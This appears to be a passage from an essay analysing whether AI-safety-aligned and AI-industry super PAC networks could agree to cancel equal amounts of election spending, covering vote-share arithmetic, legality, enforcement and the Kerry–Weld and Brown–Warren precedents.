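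| | Safety side | Industry | Safety side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks' reported totals | $63M | $54M | 54% |
| Cancel $40M on each side | $23M | $14M | 62% |
| Halve both | $31.5M | $27M | 54% |
| Independent expenditures only | $23.4M | $37.3M | 39% |
| Cancel $20M on each side | $3.4M | $17.3M | 16% |
| Halve both | $11.7M | $18.7M | 39% |

If both sides canceled equal amounts of spending, Public First would gain if it is the larger spender, as the networks' own totals show, but would lose most of its chance of winning if it is the smaller one, as the FEC's count of independent expenditures shows. The sides would have to agree on what counts as spending before they could agree on how much to cancel.

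The smaller side may accept a deal that lowers its chance of winning. If each side cancels $40 million, the chance for the industry, the smaller side here, falls by about 8 points. The industry's spending implied that it had roughly $217 million at stake, so that loss is worth $18 million. It should accept if it values $40 million for charity more than $18 million for itself.

### Who could sign, and who could check

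Leading the Future would be easy to bind to a spending limit, since a16z and the Brockmans gave nearly all of its disclosed money. But they can't agree to one for Meta, which has its own super PACs. On the safety side, Public First can't agree to one for Guardrails Alliance or Anthropic's employees. Other groups supplied about $5 million of the $18 million that supported Bores. A limit on the two main networks might move money into groups like these.

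US election law doesn't rule out such a deal. The First Amendment stops the government from capping super PACs' spending, but a private group can still choose to spend less. The Repledge opinion covers only individuals' gifts to two presidential nominees, so it doesn't settle whether two super PACs could cancel donations through a middleman. Ord knew of no obstacle to canceling gifts that aren't election contributions. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action can't be used in elections, so canceling them against money for Build American AI might be easier than canceling super PAC donations.

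Enforcement would be harder than it was in Massachusetts. Brown paid because breaking a promise in the middle of a campaign would have hurt him with voters. Few voters have heard of either AI network, so neither has much public reputation to lose. A lawsuit would probably not be resolved until after the election. Each side could instead put money in escrow and forfeit it if it broke the agreement, as Ord suggests for moral trades in general.

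Someone would then have to decide whether a side had broken the agreement. In 1996, John Kerry and William Weld, rivals for a Massachusetts Senate seat, agreed to limit their campaigns to $6.9 million each. The deal had no penalty and collapsed weeks before the vote as each accused the other of exceeding the limit. Nonprofits would make such disputes worse, because much of their advertising never appears in FEC records. Television ads would appear in station logs, but only an auditor with access to both networks' accounts could check mail, online ads and payments to other groups. Donors who chose a nonprofit to keep their names private may refuse to allow such an audit.

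An auditor still couldn't tell whether a canceled gift would otherwise have been made. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. In July 2026, Leading the Future could have offered to cancel the Brockmans' second $25 million in exchange for $25 million from the safety side. Brockman had already told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more, but the public didn't learn this until September 30. Such a trade would also reward a network for announcing more money than it expected to raise. The sides could avoid this by trading only money that donors had already given.

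### If the industry spends anyway

If the industry won't agree to a limit, safety-aligned donors can still choose to spend less. That helps their chances only if the industry also cuts its spending, and by a similar proportion. Suppose Public First had spent $31.5 million instead of $63 million. To keep its 54 percent share of the two groups' combined spending, it would have needed Leading the Future to cut its spending from $54 million to $27 million, or by 86 cents for each dollar Public First held back.

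The evidence doesn't support a response that large. In the Bores race, Leading the Future added at most 53 cents for each dollar Public First spent, and probably much less. At that rate, the industry would have cut its spending to about $37 million, and the safety side's share would have fallen to 46 percent. If the industry had cut nothing, the share would have fallen to 37 percent.

A donor might accept a lower chance of winning in return for $31.5 million to spend on something else. But UA.News reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and a16z could pay for that alone. Holding back first would also weaken the case for a mutual limit, because the industry would gain nothing by agreeing to limit its own spending if safety-aligned donors had already left elections. Brown and Warren signed one after outside groups had attacked them both, when each had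 reason to fear what the other's allies would spend next.
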